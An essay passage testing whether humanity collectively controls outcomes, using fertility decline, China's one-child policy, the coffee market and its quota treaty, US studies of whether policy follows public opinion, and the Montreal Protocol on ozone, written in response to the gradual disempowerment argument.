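*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that Hanson mistakes selection for failure. If a liberal culture with few children gives way to the Amish, it argues, a healthy evolutionary system is working as it should. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things in their own culture that would disappear with it, as admirers of Roman culture had reason to regret its replacement by a Christian one. That is a good reason for people within a culture to worry, but it doesn't show that anything has gone wrong for humanity as a whole.

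Others expect fertility to recover by itself. People from large families tend to have somewhat larger families, so each generation should contain more people inclined to have children. Hanson's *How Long Will Population Fall?* describes a 2019 paper that built this tendency into a population forecast and got a world fertility rate of 2.21 in 2100, against 1.82 without it. Hanson doubts that this effect will be strong enough. He cites a later study that found that transmission within families isn't enough to produce long-term growth, and asks why the effect didn't appear during Rome's decline or the last few centuries of falling fertility. A coauthor of the 2019 paper replied that anyone offering a cultural explanation must still show how culture can keep outweighing an effect that accumulates with every generation.

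The forecast of collapse is the weakest part of Hanson's argument. The Amish number about 400,000. Doubling every twenty years would bring them to about 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three, but they would have to keep their customs and most of their children in the community throughout. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* also doubts that innovation depends so heavily on population size. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, says that his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, argue that universities and other specialized institutions have made progress less dependent on population, though Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics.

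The objection most relevant to collective control comes from a reader of Overcoming Bias. Science now lets societies find better ways of growing food without first losing people to famine, and the reader argues that they may likewise be able to notice bad customs and change them without dying out. The reader concedes that some problems may be too subtle for this, or too hard to persuade people about. Low fertility is easy to notice, but South Korea has tried to raise it for twenty years with modest results.

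### Who chooses the total

Suppose every couple in a country wants one child but also hopes the next generation will be as large as their own. A couple could have a second child for the country's sake, but raising the child would take years of work and money and add only one person to the population. So each couple has one child, and the next generation is half the size, which nobody wanted. The country's birth rate depends on how many children people want for themselves, and hardly at all on how large they want the population to be.

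How many children a couple wants also depends on what other couples do. Where most parents pay for evening tutoring, a family that can afford it for only one child may stop at one. The same parents might have had two if everyone had spent less on tutoring, but no family can bring that about alone.

Each couple controls only the size of its own family, and humanity does not collectively control the overall birth rate. Couples have more control than their great-grandparents, who had no reliable contraception, and this is one reason the birth rate fell.

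Falling birth rates fit poorly with Assadi's idea of an evolutionary future, in which competition rewards whoever adopts the winning practice. Competition over schools and careers may push births down, but over time, groups that have few children shrink relative to groups that have many.

Leaving the number of births to couples is also partly a collective decision, because a public that could force births up but declines to has made a choice, even if it dislikes the result. Legislatures legalized contraception, and governments that want more babies mostly offer money rather than ban birth control. In *When It Comes to Fertility, How Can All Other Things Ever Be Equal?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the historian Matthew Connelly asks who would want a society that maximizes fertility by pressuring couples, at the expense of liberty, prosperity and health.

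### China's one-child policy

China's government tried to control the total number of births. In 1980 the Communist Party called on couples to stop at one child, and officials enforced the limit with permits, fines and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilizations. Many rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl. The state allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021.

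China's fertility rate fell most sharply before the one-child limit, from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three by 1980. The state also contributed to that decline, through a 1970s campaign that pressed people to marry later, space births further apart and have fewer children.

Chinese officials say that birth planning prevented 400 million births. The sociologists Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong argued in 2015 that this figure was greatly exaggerated, because economic development would have brought most of the later decline in fertility anyway. Fertility also dropped below replacement in South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand, which had family planning programmes but no one-child rule. The demographer Daniel Goodkind disagreed in 2017. He estimated what China's population would have been if its fertility had followed the path of comparable countries, and concluded that birth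 restrictions since the early 1970s had reduced the 2015 population by 360 to 520 million people. The lower figure is based on a comparison with Vietnam, which had its own two-child policy.

Both sides estimate how many births China would have had without the one-child limit, and the answer depends on which countries they use for comparison. The years after the limit ended in 2016 are easier to interpret. Births fell from about 18 million that year to about 9 million in 2023, partly because there were fewer women of childbearing age. If the limit had still been the main thing keeping families small, ending it should have produced a lasting rise in births. By then most couples seem to have wanted small families, or to have felt unable to afford larger ones. Enforcing a limit was easier for the government than getting couples to want more children.

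### How much control people have over births

No one directed the worldwide fall in fertility. China's government came closest to directing one within a single country, but the size of its effect is disputed.

Birth rates respond strongly to what people want for their own families, but hardly at all to what they want for the population. Money or circumstances can keep people from having the families they want. Even so, birth rates respond to people's wishes much more than the spread of farming did. If couples everywhere wanted four children as much as they now want one or two, the world's fertility rate would be higher, even though nobody would be controlling it.

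Societies' ability to reverse falling birth rates is limited and slow. South Korea did not adopt a plan to raise births until more than twenty years after its fertility rate fell below replacement. Some effects of that delay are irreversible, because fewer girls born in 2005 means fewer potential mothers in 2035. The recent rebound shows that the rate can rise again, but at 0.9 children per woman it would still have to more than double to reach replacement.

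Would-be parents have leverage over states, which need future workers, taxpayers and soldiers. South Korea's government pays newlyweds for that reason. But couples do not bargain together, and few postpone children to win concessions. Their leverage would shrink if machines did the work and generated the money for pensions, because governments would then have less reason to make children affordable.

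## The world coffee market

Like the birth rate, the world's coffee supply results from people's separate choices, and nobody sets the total. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) uses coffee as its example of an economy that serves people without a plan. Anyone in a rich area can reliably buy a cup, thanks to farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas who mostly act out of self-interest. The economy "appears to helpfully provide goods and services" because coffee drinkers have money, which they get mainly by working.

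Coffee is also a useful test because governments tried to steer the market by treaty for much of the period from 1963 to 1989, so we can compare it with and without their intervention.

### Who decides, and how prices connect them

About 12.5 million farms grow coffee, most of them smaller than five hectares, according to *The Grounds for Sharing* (2024), the French research group BASIC's study of coffee sold in German shops. Each grower decides whether to plant, keep or uproot trees. Traders choose which beans to buy and where to ship them, roasters choose the blend, and retailers largely set the shelf price. Drinkers choose from what is on the shelf, and their choices affect what shops stock next. Between 2017 and 2022, German sales of whole beans grew by 39 per cent, while sales of ground coffee and single-serve portions fell by 22 per cent. Roasters and shops could follow that change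 in taste without anyone telling them to.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained how so many separate decisions can fit together. He argued against central planning because much of the knowledge an economy needs is about temporary local circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. The people on the spot have this knowledge, and no central board could collect it all in time to use it.

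Hayek's example is tin. Suppose that someone finds a new use for the metal, or that a source of supply disappears. Either way, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and users economize without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer, so the people who use them adjust as well. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although hardly any of them know why. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications system and stressed that it was "not the product of human design" but something people had stumbled upon.

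A frost in Brazil has the same effect on coffee. After the frost of 1994 the world price more than doubled within a year, according to Pablo Dubois, then head of operations at the International Coffee Organization, the intergovernmental body for the trade (*Improving Market Conditions for Coffee Producers*, 2006). A drinker who cut back and a farmer who planted more trees were both responding to the frost, whether or not they had heard of it. But a new coffee tree takes years to bear fruit, and a farmer who sees a high price cannot see how many other farmers are planting because of it. Growers were right to plant more, but together they planted too much, and by 1999 the world harvest was 35 per cent larger than in 1995 and the price was 38 per cent lower.

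Hayek's argument explains how people adjust to a shortage, but not who gains from it. Some people learn more than the price, and learn it sooner. The sociologist John Talbot compared the severe frosts of 1975 and 1994. After the 1975 frost, trading companies were unsure of the damage and reacted gradually, so producing countries enjoyed a long period of high prices. By 1994, the companies could quickly find out how bad the frost was, and they controlled the financial instruments that set the world price, so they captured most of the extra profit.

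### One euro, one vote

People influence a market by what they can pay, so someone who wants a thing badly but has no money has no effect on how much of it others produce. Suppose a hectare of land can grow either coffee for export or maize for nearby villages. If the villagers are too poor to match what coffee buyers offer, the owner will grow coffee, even if the villagers need the maize far more than anyone abroad needs the coffee.

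Little of the retail price of coffee reaches the growers. BASIC estimates that coffee in German shops cost €9.71 a kilogram on average in 2021. Growers received €2.05 of this and had €0.41 left after costs such as fertilizer and hired workers, which also had to pay for the family's own labour. Roasters and retailers received about €4.20 between them. After wages, rent, advertising and other costs, roasters made a profit of €0.20 and retailers €0.61. The German government collected €2.19 through a flat tax on coffee, more than the growers received, and also charged value-added tax.

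The share varies with the year and the country. BASIC's figures leave out cafés and come from a year of high coffee prices. Oxfam (2001) found during a slump that the export price had dropped below 7 per cent of the retail price, and GIZ (2020), the German development agency, puts a Ugandan farmer's share at 5 to 10 per cent of the store price. A small share is not in itself unfair, because roasting and selling coffee also cost money. BASIC's *A German coffee market characterized by a disconnection in prices* (2024) has a more telling finding. Capsules sell for 4.5 times as much as ground coffee, yet the grower's net income hardly rises, so the extra money drinkers pay for convenience mainly benefits the firms that supply it.

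### What the price leaves out

GIZ warns that coffee growing can cause erosion and water shortages in the long term, and that many poor growers clear forest to plant more. People downstream who lose their water have no part in the sale. Unless someone makes the grower or the buyer pay for the damage, the price doesn't reflect it, and Hayek's mechanism gives nobody a reason to avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the coffee trade has market failures. They also write that markets have no built-in ethical prohibitions, and cite human trafficking as an industry that demand sustains.

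Drinkers can try to buy according to their values. Coffee with a certification label made up 40 per cent of German coffee sales in 2021, and BASIC finds that growers who supply certified coffee generally earn more. But one household's purchases have almost no effect on growers' incomes overall, just as one couple's decision to have a child has almost no effect on the size of the next generation. Giving every grower a decent income takes some form of joint action, which governments attempted.

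### The International Coffee Agreement

In the late 1950s growers produced far more coffee than people would buy, and prices collapsed. This was serious for poor countries, ten of which earned more than half their export income from coffee in 1962/63. The United States, the largest buyer, had long been wary of interfering with commodity prices but changed its policy in 1961, when it was trying to promote development in Latin America during the Cold War. Governments negotiated the International Coffee Agreement at the United Nations in 1962, and it took effect in 1963. According to Dubois's *The International Coffee Organization 1963-2013*, the agreement's first members accounted for about 95 per cent of world exports and 90 per cent of imports.

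A council of member governments decided how much coffee exporters could sell to member countries each year, and gave each exporter a quota based mainly on its past exports. From 1965 the council also aimed to keep the price within a range, at first 38 to 44 US cents a pound. The organization could cut quotas to make coffee scarcer if the price fell below the range, and exporters could sell more if it rose above. Later agreements kept this principle, with a range of 120 to 140 cents throughout the 1980s.

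Every exporter had a reason to sell more than its quota while the others kept to theirs. From 1969, each shipment to a member country needed a stamped certificate of origin. The organization issued the stamps every quarter, up to the exporter's quota, and importing countries checked the certificates at their borders. The fishers of Alanya, in Assadi's example, could watch one another's boats, but coffee exporters depended on importing countries to enforce limits that raised the price of those countries' own coffee.

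Countries outside the agreement could buy coffee without limit, often at 20 to 40 per cent less than members paid, and smugglers sent some of this "tourist coffee" back to member countries. Dubois maintains that there was never enough of it to undo the agreement's effect on prices. A more basic weakness was that the agreement could keep coffee off the market but could not produce more after a bad harvest. Members had already dropped the quotas in 1973 because they could not agree on prices. When the 1975 frost sent prices soaring, quotas served no purpose, and members did not bring them back until 1980.

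### How the quotas ended

By the 1980s drinkers increasingly wanted mild arabica, the higher-quality coffee that Costa Rica, Mexico and others grew. Export quotas were based largely on past exports and did not keep up with this shift. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró report in *Mild arabica coffee trade at a time of market regulation* that Costa Rica had to sell about as much coffee at a discount outside the quota system as it sold within it.

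The members voted on two proposals in July 1989. Brazil, Colombia, most other exporters and the European Community wanted to extend the agreement first and redistribute quotas afterwards. Costa Rica's group, Indonesia and the United States wanted a larger share for mild coffees immediately. Neither proposal won the required majorities, so members extended the agreement without quotas.

Talbot, writing in the Los Angeles Times (2001), blamed the Reagan administration's drive for free trade. American opposition mattered, but the producers were also divided. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró also mention the end of the Cold War, which reduced the incentive to support poor countries through quotas. That is less convincing as an immediate cause, because the quotas ended four months before the Berlin Wall opened.

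The world price soon fell by about half. In 1992 it reached its lowest level in twenty years, according to Foli's *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*. The average price paid to growers fell from 62.5 cents a pound in 1988/89 to 43.2 cents in 1992/93. The 1994 frost pushed it up to 113 cents, but by 2001/02 it had fallen to 31. Many growers could not cover their costs. Dubois describes families who left for the cities, emigrated illegally or planted drug crops, while retail sales of coffee in rich countries kept rising.

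Vietnam's expansion, as well as the end of the quotas, contributed to that second slump. Vietnam grew barely 0.5 per cent of the world's coffee in 1987 and had become the second-largest producer by about 2000. Quotas might have slowed this expansion, since they gave countries less reason to grow more than they could export. In the 1990s, exporting countries tried to hold coffee back without the importers and failed.

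### Who gained from the quotas

Dubois calculates that the real price averaged about 185 cents a pound from 1963 to 1989, against 125 to 130 cents in the periods before and after. After allowing for costs such as storage, he estimates the gain in export earnings at around 30 per cent, or more than $40 billion in total. He worked for the organization whose record he was assessing, and his average includes the years after the 1975 frost, when prices were high and no quotas applied. Still, he says several economists' models give a similar figure for earnings.

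Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró cite a study that found the quotas raised prices by 47 per cent in 1982 and 16 per cent in 1983. They also cite Akiyama and Varangis, who concluded that the quotas stabilized prices and reduced risk for small producing countries, but lowered most of those countries' real income while benefiting the large ones. Foli concludes that no version of the agreement stabilized prices for long. These two conclusions about price stability can both be right because they cover different periods. Coggins calls the coffee agreement the exemplar among five notable commodity agreements and says that the other four, including the tin agreement, which Hayek used as an example, had modest success at best.

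Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró also studied exports from 1949 to 2010 and found that the agreement was associated with larger exports from Colombia for most of its duration and smaller exports from Costa Rica throughout. However, they measured exports in tonnes, and quotas raise prices by limiting the tonnes exported. Costa Rica may therefore have lost less income than its smaller exports suggest.

Growers seem to have gained much less from the quotas than their countries did. Dubois's figures imply that growers received about 54 per cent of the world price in the 1980s, under quotas, and about 78 per cent from 1990 to 2005. Their average price fell only from 69 to 64 cents, though inflation made the real loss larger. Much of the extra money that drinkers in importing countries paid under the quotas must have gone to exporters and governments in the producing countries.

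### Responsive, but to whom?

No one has steered the coffee market since 1989, but it still responds to what people want. If drinkers everywhere switched to tea, roasters would buy fewer beans and growers would eventually uproot their trees. The drops in Hanson's river have no such effect on its course. Under the treaty, governments did steer the market, and this made it slower to respond to the growing taste for mild coffee. Evidence that nobody steers is therefore not evidence that people's wishes make no difference.

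An objector can accept all this and still call the market a poor form of collective control. A market gives people influence roughly in proportion to their income, and few people would say that a country's citizens governed themselves if their votes were allotted that way. Buyers also choose only their own purchases, not whether the world should have more coffee or more forest, or cheap coffee or better-paid growers.

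This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a well-stocked shop proves that humanity controls its future, but it does not show that people have nothing to lose. People with small incomes have little influence on what the economy produces, and that influence can shrink further, as it did for growers after 1989. The treaty did not give everyone an equal say either, because votes in the coffee council depended on each country's trade and growers had none of their own. Control through spending is also fragile, because most people get their money from work that machines might do instead. Kulveit and colleagues treat consumer spending and labour's share of income as rough signs of how far the economy still depends on people.

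### Correction and leverage in the coffee trade

When governments steered the coffee market, they tried to control only its price and volume. A drinker who dislikes a coffee can buy another tomorrow, and a grower who regrets planting trees can replace them over several years, but correcting the market as a whole is much harder. Dubois wrote in 2006 that growers had earned more under quotas, but that rich countries' opposition to regulating trade made it unrealistic to bring quotas back.

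Drinkers have leverage because sellers need their money. Coffee depends on growers, but their leverage is limited because a roaster who finds one country's beans too expensive can buy another's or put more of the cheaper robusta beans in the blend. Quotas gave exporting countries a way to hold back coffee together. In 1983 Costa Rica's president, Luis Alberto Monge, warned the American ambassador that a lower quota could endanger social peace, but the country still got little more than before. Without quotas, growers lost bargaining power even though demand for coffee had not fallen, because buyers could do without any particular group of them.

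## Public opinion and policy in the United States

Elections give every voter one vote, whereas markets give people influence in proportion to what they can spend. Voting is also the clearest example of explicit alignment. If voters hardly affect what their government does, the objectors can argue that even an institution built for collective control fails to provide it. Political scientists have studied voters' influence on policy most closely in the United States, where they can compare decades of opinion polls with the laws that followed.

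### How Gilens and Page measured influence

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Gilens and Page studied 1,779 cases from 1981 to 2002 in which a national survey asked whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. Gilens and his assistants searched news reports, government data and other records to find out whether the government made each change within four years. They left out constitutional amendments, Supreme Court rulings and changes the government made only in part.

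Gilens estimated from each survey how support varied with income. People at the 50th income percentile represented average citizens. People at the 90th percentile, with household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, stood in for economic elites. For interest groups, he took the organizations on *Fortune* magazine's lists of powerful lobbies, added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, and recorded where each stood on each proposal. He combined their positions like this:

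Alignment = ln(strongly in favour + ½ × somewhat in favour + 1) − ln(strongly opposed + ½ × somewhat opposed + 1)

Because of the logarithms, each additional group on one side changes the score less than the one before. Five groups strongly opposed and none in favour give a score of about −1.8, while ten strongly opposed give about −2.4.

Gilens and Page then estimated how well each group's wishes predicted whether a policy passed, first separately and then with all three in the same equation. The second step is meant to isolate each group's independent influence, by asking whether a policy is likelier to pass when more average citizens want it and the wishes of the other two stay the same. The coefficients were:

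| Whose wishes | Alone | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A coefficient of 0.03 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the other two groups were neutral, a proposal had about a 30 per cent chance of passing whether few or most average citizens supported it. The chance of passing rose from 18 to 45 per cent as support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five.

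Average citizens still often got what they wanted. Their opinions and those of the affluent had a correlation of 0.78 after Gilens and Page adjusted for survey error, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still often satisfy average citizens. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". They also found that when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time, partly, they argue, because federalism and the separation of powers make change difficult.

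However, the wishes of all three groups together account for only 7.4 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes in the model.

### How often the affluent get their way

*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed in 1,594 of the same 1,779 cases, or 89.6 per cent. In the other 185, the affluent won 98 times and the middle 87, a split of 53 to 47 per cent that could easily be due to chance. Bashir (2015) had also found that the middle won 47 per cent of the cases where the two groups disagreed. Many journalists had taken the original paper to mean that the rich always win.

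A win rate is poor evidence of influence, though. Of the middle's 87 wins, 67 were cases in which the affluent wanted a change and did not get it. Since most proposals fail anyway, a group that opposes change will often win without doing anything. Branham and colleagues found that a proposal passed 37 per cent of the time when only the affluent favoured it and 26 per cent of the time when only the middle did. Proposals with majority support only among people at the 10th income percentile passed 19 per cent of the time, slightly less often than those that no group favoured.

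In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), Gilens argued that policy did not match middle-class wishes often enough to satisfy middle-income Americans, because the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. The political scientist Peter Enns replied that such policies made up only 5.1 per cent of the data. He calculated in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that treating both groups equally on these policies would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. These may still matter a great deal if, as in Gilens's examples, they include the minimum wage and trade with Japan.

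### Whose opinions count

Counting how often average citizens get the policies they want cannot show whether their opinions caused those policies. To establish that, researchers must separate the effect of those opinions from the effect of very similar opinions held by other groups, and both Bashir and Enns doubt that Gilens and Page did this.

Bashir simulated a country in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent. He reported that Gilens and Page's method wrongly put average citizens' influence near zero in more than a fifth of trials. Gilens reran the code and found that it had kept only about 5 per cent of the simulated data sets, those in which average citizens' opinions by chance had an unusually weak link with policy. Without that filter, and without a step that turned outcomes into yes or no, fewer than 1 per cent of the estimates were near zero.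 The simulation is therefore weak evidence against the original result.

Enns (2026) raises a more serious objection in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. In earlier work, Gilens studied only policies on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points, and also found that policy followed the rich and ignored the poor. Enns argues that this selection produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

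As an invented example, suppose that policies the rich like more than the poor do pass 35 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of poor people support them, and 45 per cent of the time when 50 per cent do. Policies the rich like less than the poor do pass 25 per cent of the time when 50 per cent of poor people support them, and 35 per cent of the time when 70 per cent do. Within each group, policies with more support among the poor pass more often. But if the two groups are equally large and we combine them, policies pass 35 per cent of the time whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of poor people support them, so the poor seem to have no influence.

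Enns confirmed that Gilens's method could find unequal influence in Gilens's data even if rich and poor had equal influence. He simulated a country in which their influence was exactly equal, and the method estimated the influence of the poor at −0.01 and of the rich at 0.49, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 Gilens had found in the real data. When Enns allowed for the difference between the two sets of policies, the real estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich.

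That does not prove that the poor have as much influence as the rich. Enns also simulated countries in which only one of the two groups had influence, and the corrected method still gave nearly equal estimates for both. The groups' opinions are too similar to tell from these data which group the government follows. He thinks the 2014 model has a similar weakness, because its results depend heavily on how much of the similarity one attributes to survey error.

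Enns treats the public as a single group and finds that its opinions predict policy about as well as interest groups' positions do, even after controlling for those positions. The public as a whole and its richest tenth mostly want the same things, so this is better evidence that policy follows opinion than that it follows everyone's opinion and not just that of the rich.

In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026), a post on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes. Policies are still more likely to pass if the affluent like them more than others do, which sounds much like the usual claim that money buys influence. Enns doubts that this pattern is an advantage for the affluent, because it also makes policies that most of them oppose more likely to pass. In 1986, for example, only 17 per cent of affluent people wanted to cut Medicare,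 the health insurance programme for older people, by $700 million, but support was even lower among the poor.

They agree that these polls do not measure the opinions of the truly rich. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to a family of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page had argued that people at this income level hold opinions similar to those of the top 2 per cent, but Enns doubts that their opinions can represent those of billionaires.

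Polls also cover only proposals that somebody thought worth asking about. A reader of Gelman's blog suggested that ideas rarely reach that stage without the support of some faction of the very rich. If so, the greatest inequality in influence would occur before any poll is taken, and counting how often each income group gets the policies it prefers would understate that inequality.

### The public as a thermostat

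The studies so far ask what people wanted at one moment and what the government did next. But people also change their answers once the government has acted. In 1995 Christopher Wlezien, one of Branham's co-authors, proposed a model of this two-way process that compares the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. The model has two parts:

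R = P* − P

Change in P next year = a + b × R + effect of the party in power

P is the current level of a policy, such as defence spending, and P* is the level the public wants. R is the public's demand for more or less of that policy. If people want to spend 100 and the government spends 80, many will tell a pollster that it should spend more. If it then spends 95, fewer will say so, even though nobody's preferred level has changed. If spending reaches 110, the public will start to ask for cuts. The second line describes how the government responds. If b is greater than zero, policy moves in the direction the public asks for.

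American defence spending is the standard example of public demand for a policy falling as the government provides more of it. In 1980 more than half of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, thought the country spent too little on arms. After several years of rapid spending growth under Ronald Reagan, fewer than one in five did. Part of that fall probably reflects a change in the public's preferred level of spending (P*), since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran had alarmed people in 1980. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka found that opinion responded to spending and spending responded to opinion in the United States, Britain and Canada, though not equally in every policy area.

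The thermostatic model of public opinion helps explain why a public that influences its government may never look satisfied. Voters who elect a party to move policy left often want the shift to stop sooner than the party does. A government that quickly meets demands also leaves few unmet demands for pollsters to find.

The model matters for the question of control because it requires neither a plan nor an expert public. People need to know only roughly whether they want more or less than they are getting, and repeated adjustments correct policy over time. Hanson's swimmer also steers a little in this way, but voters can do so every few years. The thermostat comparison is limited because politicians, lobbies and the press all try to influence P*, the equivalent of the temperature setting. The model also covers only more or less of what the government already does, and it does not show whose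 preferences policy follows. If rich and poor change their minds together, a government that followed only the rich would produce the same curves.

### Evidence from other democracies

Researchers who applied Gilens's approach to the Netherlands and Norway found that policy followed the preferences of the affluent much more closely than those of the poor, even though private money plays a smaller part in elections in most of Europe than in the United States. This could mean that campaign money is not the main cause of political inequality. It could also mean that the method finds inequality wherever rich and poor hold similar views, since Enns's criticism of the approach also applies to studies that copied it abroad.

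Other political scientists have studied taxes and benefits instead of polls. They found that policy in rich democracies largely serves the economic interests of the middle class, and that this has changed little as incomes have grown more unequal. This is evidence about who gains from policy, but the policies that benefit people may differ from the ones they say they want.

Party may also matter more than income. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) examined 49 US Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent and neglected that of party. If so, an election that changes the party in power can change whose preferences policy follows.

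Another reader of Gelman's blog pointed out that Switzerland offers a more direct test. Swiss citizens who collect enough signatures can force a national vote on a law that parliament has passed, and voters sometimes overturn it. Researchers could check whether the poor vote against such laws more often than the rich do. The same reader noted that people who tell pollsters they want higher taxes on the rich often vote otherwise, so even perfect polling data might not show what people would choose.

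### Matching what people want by coincidence

Representation by coincidence occurs when policy matches what a group wants, but not because the group wants it. Suppose a government listens only to the affluent, and everybody wants clean drinking water. Everybody gets it, and a survey would show that policy matches what the poor want. But if the poor changed their minds and the affluent did not, the policy would stay the same.

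This distinction affects the warning about gradual disempowerment because Kulveit and colleagues treat a societal system as aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. By that standard, the American government could be fairly well aligned with average citizens even if Gilens and Page were right and those citizens had no independent influence. Someone could therefore accept the warning's first premise, that today's systems serve people fairly well, and still deny that most people have any control to lose.

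However, people can lose benefits they got by coincidence. Affluent Americans want many of the same things as their neighbours partly because they use the same roads, breathe the same air and need healthy, educated workers. If AI did the work, the interests of the affluent might diverge from everyone else's. If Gilens and Page are right, other Americans' wishes never counted, so nothing would force policy to keep serving them. That would make the warning more urgent in one respect, although it would be more about lost benefits than lost control.

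Policy could also match public opinion because powerful groups have persuaded people to want it. Gilens and Page acknowledge that interest groups and policymakers put much effort into shaping opinion, which could help explain why rich and average citizens agree so often. A system that changed people's wishes to fit its policies would score well on satisfaction. Assadi's question of what people would have wanted beforehand is a useful check, although pollsters rarely have the answer.

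### Rule by a few and rule by nobody

People often confuse two complaints about modern government. One is that most citizens lack control because a small number of people hold it. The other is that humanity as a whole lacks control because competition and accident determine what happens.

Gilens and Page's results support the complaint that ordinary people lack control, but count against the complaint that nobody has it. If affluent people and business lobbies shape federal policy, then some people deliberately influence what the state does, with some success. Calling the United States an oligarchy also implies that it has rulers. Lee, Hanson and Murphy make the second complaint, and they cannot use this evidence to support it without conceding that some people do have control.

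The model leaves 92.6 per cent of the variation unexplained, but this is not evidence that nobody was responsible. Much of the unexplained variation may reflect crude measurement, or people whom the model omits, such as party leaders, officials and billionaires.

The two complaints also call for different remedies. Limits on political donations or stronger unions might spread influence among more people, but they would not help humanity as a whole to coordinate. A world government might let humanity steer its future but still leave most people without a say. AI could worsen either problem. A few owners might use it to do without everyone else, which would concentrate human control, or decisions might pass to machines and markets that no owner could overrule. In the first case humans would still be in charge, but that would not help average citizens. One proposal tries to deal with both cases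 by defining control in terms of what a majority could bring about.

### How much control voters have

American voters choose the people who set the state's goals, rather than setting those goals collectively themselves. Presidents and Congresses deliberately create programmes, cut taxes and go to war, within limits. Branham and colleagues suggest that the rich did less well under Lyndon Johnson and Barack Obama than under Reagan, which implies that the choice of government makes a difference. The country therefore has a good deal of deliberate control over its direction, though the public exercises much less of it directly.

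Policy responds somewhat to public opinion. In Branham and colleagues' count, proposals passed 40 per cent of the time when majorities of poor, middle-income and affluent people all favoured them, and 24 per cent of the time when none did. This 16-point gap is modest, and some of it may come from officials persuading the public to support what they already intend to do. The thermostat studies are stronger evidence because they follow opinion and policy over time. It remains unsettled how much policy responds to the rich compared with the poor.

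The public has considerable power to correct mistakes because it can remove a government. But it is better at stopping new policies than at undoing old ones, since even when a large majority wants a change, it usually doesn't happen within four years. This protects people from hasty mistakes but makes it slow to fix those already in law.

Voters have leverage because politicians need their votes and the state needs their taxes and work. Rich donors also have leverage because campaigns need money. For average citizens, the vote may be a weaker protection than the state's economic dependence on them, because a government that could fund itself without them, as some oil-funded states nearly can, would have less to fear from ignoring election results.

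## The repair of the ozone layer

No electorate or government decides for the whole world. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, is the best evidence that people can still control something that affects the whole world. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. By the 1980s, industrial chemicals were destroying it. Governments agreed to end production of those chemicals and kept most of their promises, and the layer has begun to recover.

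### How scientists found the damage

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, did most of the harm. Manufacturers liked them for refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they neither burn nor poison anyone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability was itself the danger. Hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and then comes free again:

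Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A single chlorine atom from a CFC can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans, which many American shoppers had already stopped buying. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and world production of the chemicals was rising again by the early 1980s.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted such a loss. Researchers later traced it to clouds that form in the very cold air that winds trap over Antarctica in winter. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly when sunlight returns in spring.

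### The agreement of 1987

Governments had signed a first treaty, the Vienna Convention, two months before the Halley Bay paper appeared. It committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. When talks on cuts began in December 1986, the United States wanted to eliminate almost all CFCs eventually. The European Community preferred to cap factory capacity, which would have let European plants with idle capacity produce more. Ronald Reagan's cabinet was divided, and according to press reports the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty.

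Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), pushed the two sides towards a compromise. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in Montreal on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze their consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels and to halve it by about 1999. Poorer countries that used little had ten more years to comply.

The negotiators signed the treaty before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. A research team was still flying aircraft into the hole from southern Chile that month, and it announced its strongest evidence two weeks after the signing.

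### Trade limits and the fund for poorer countries

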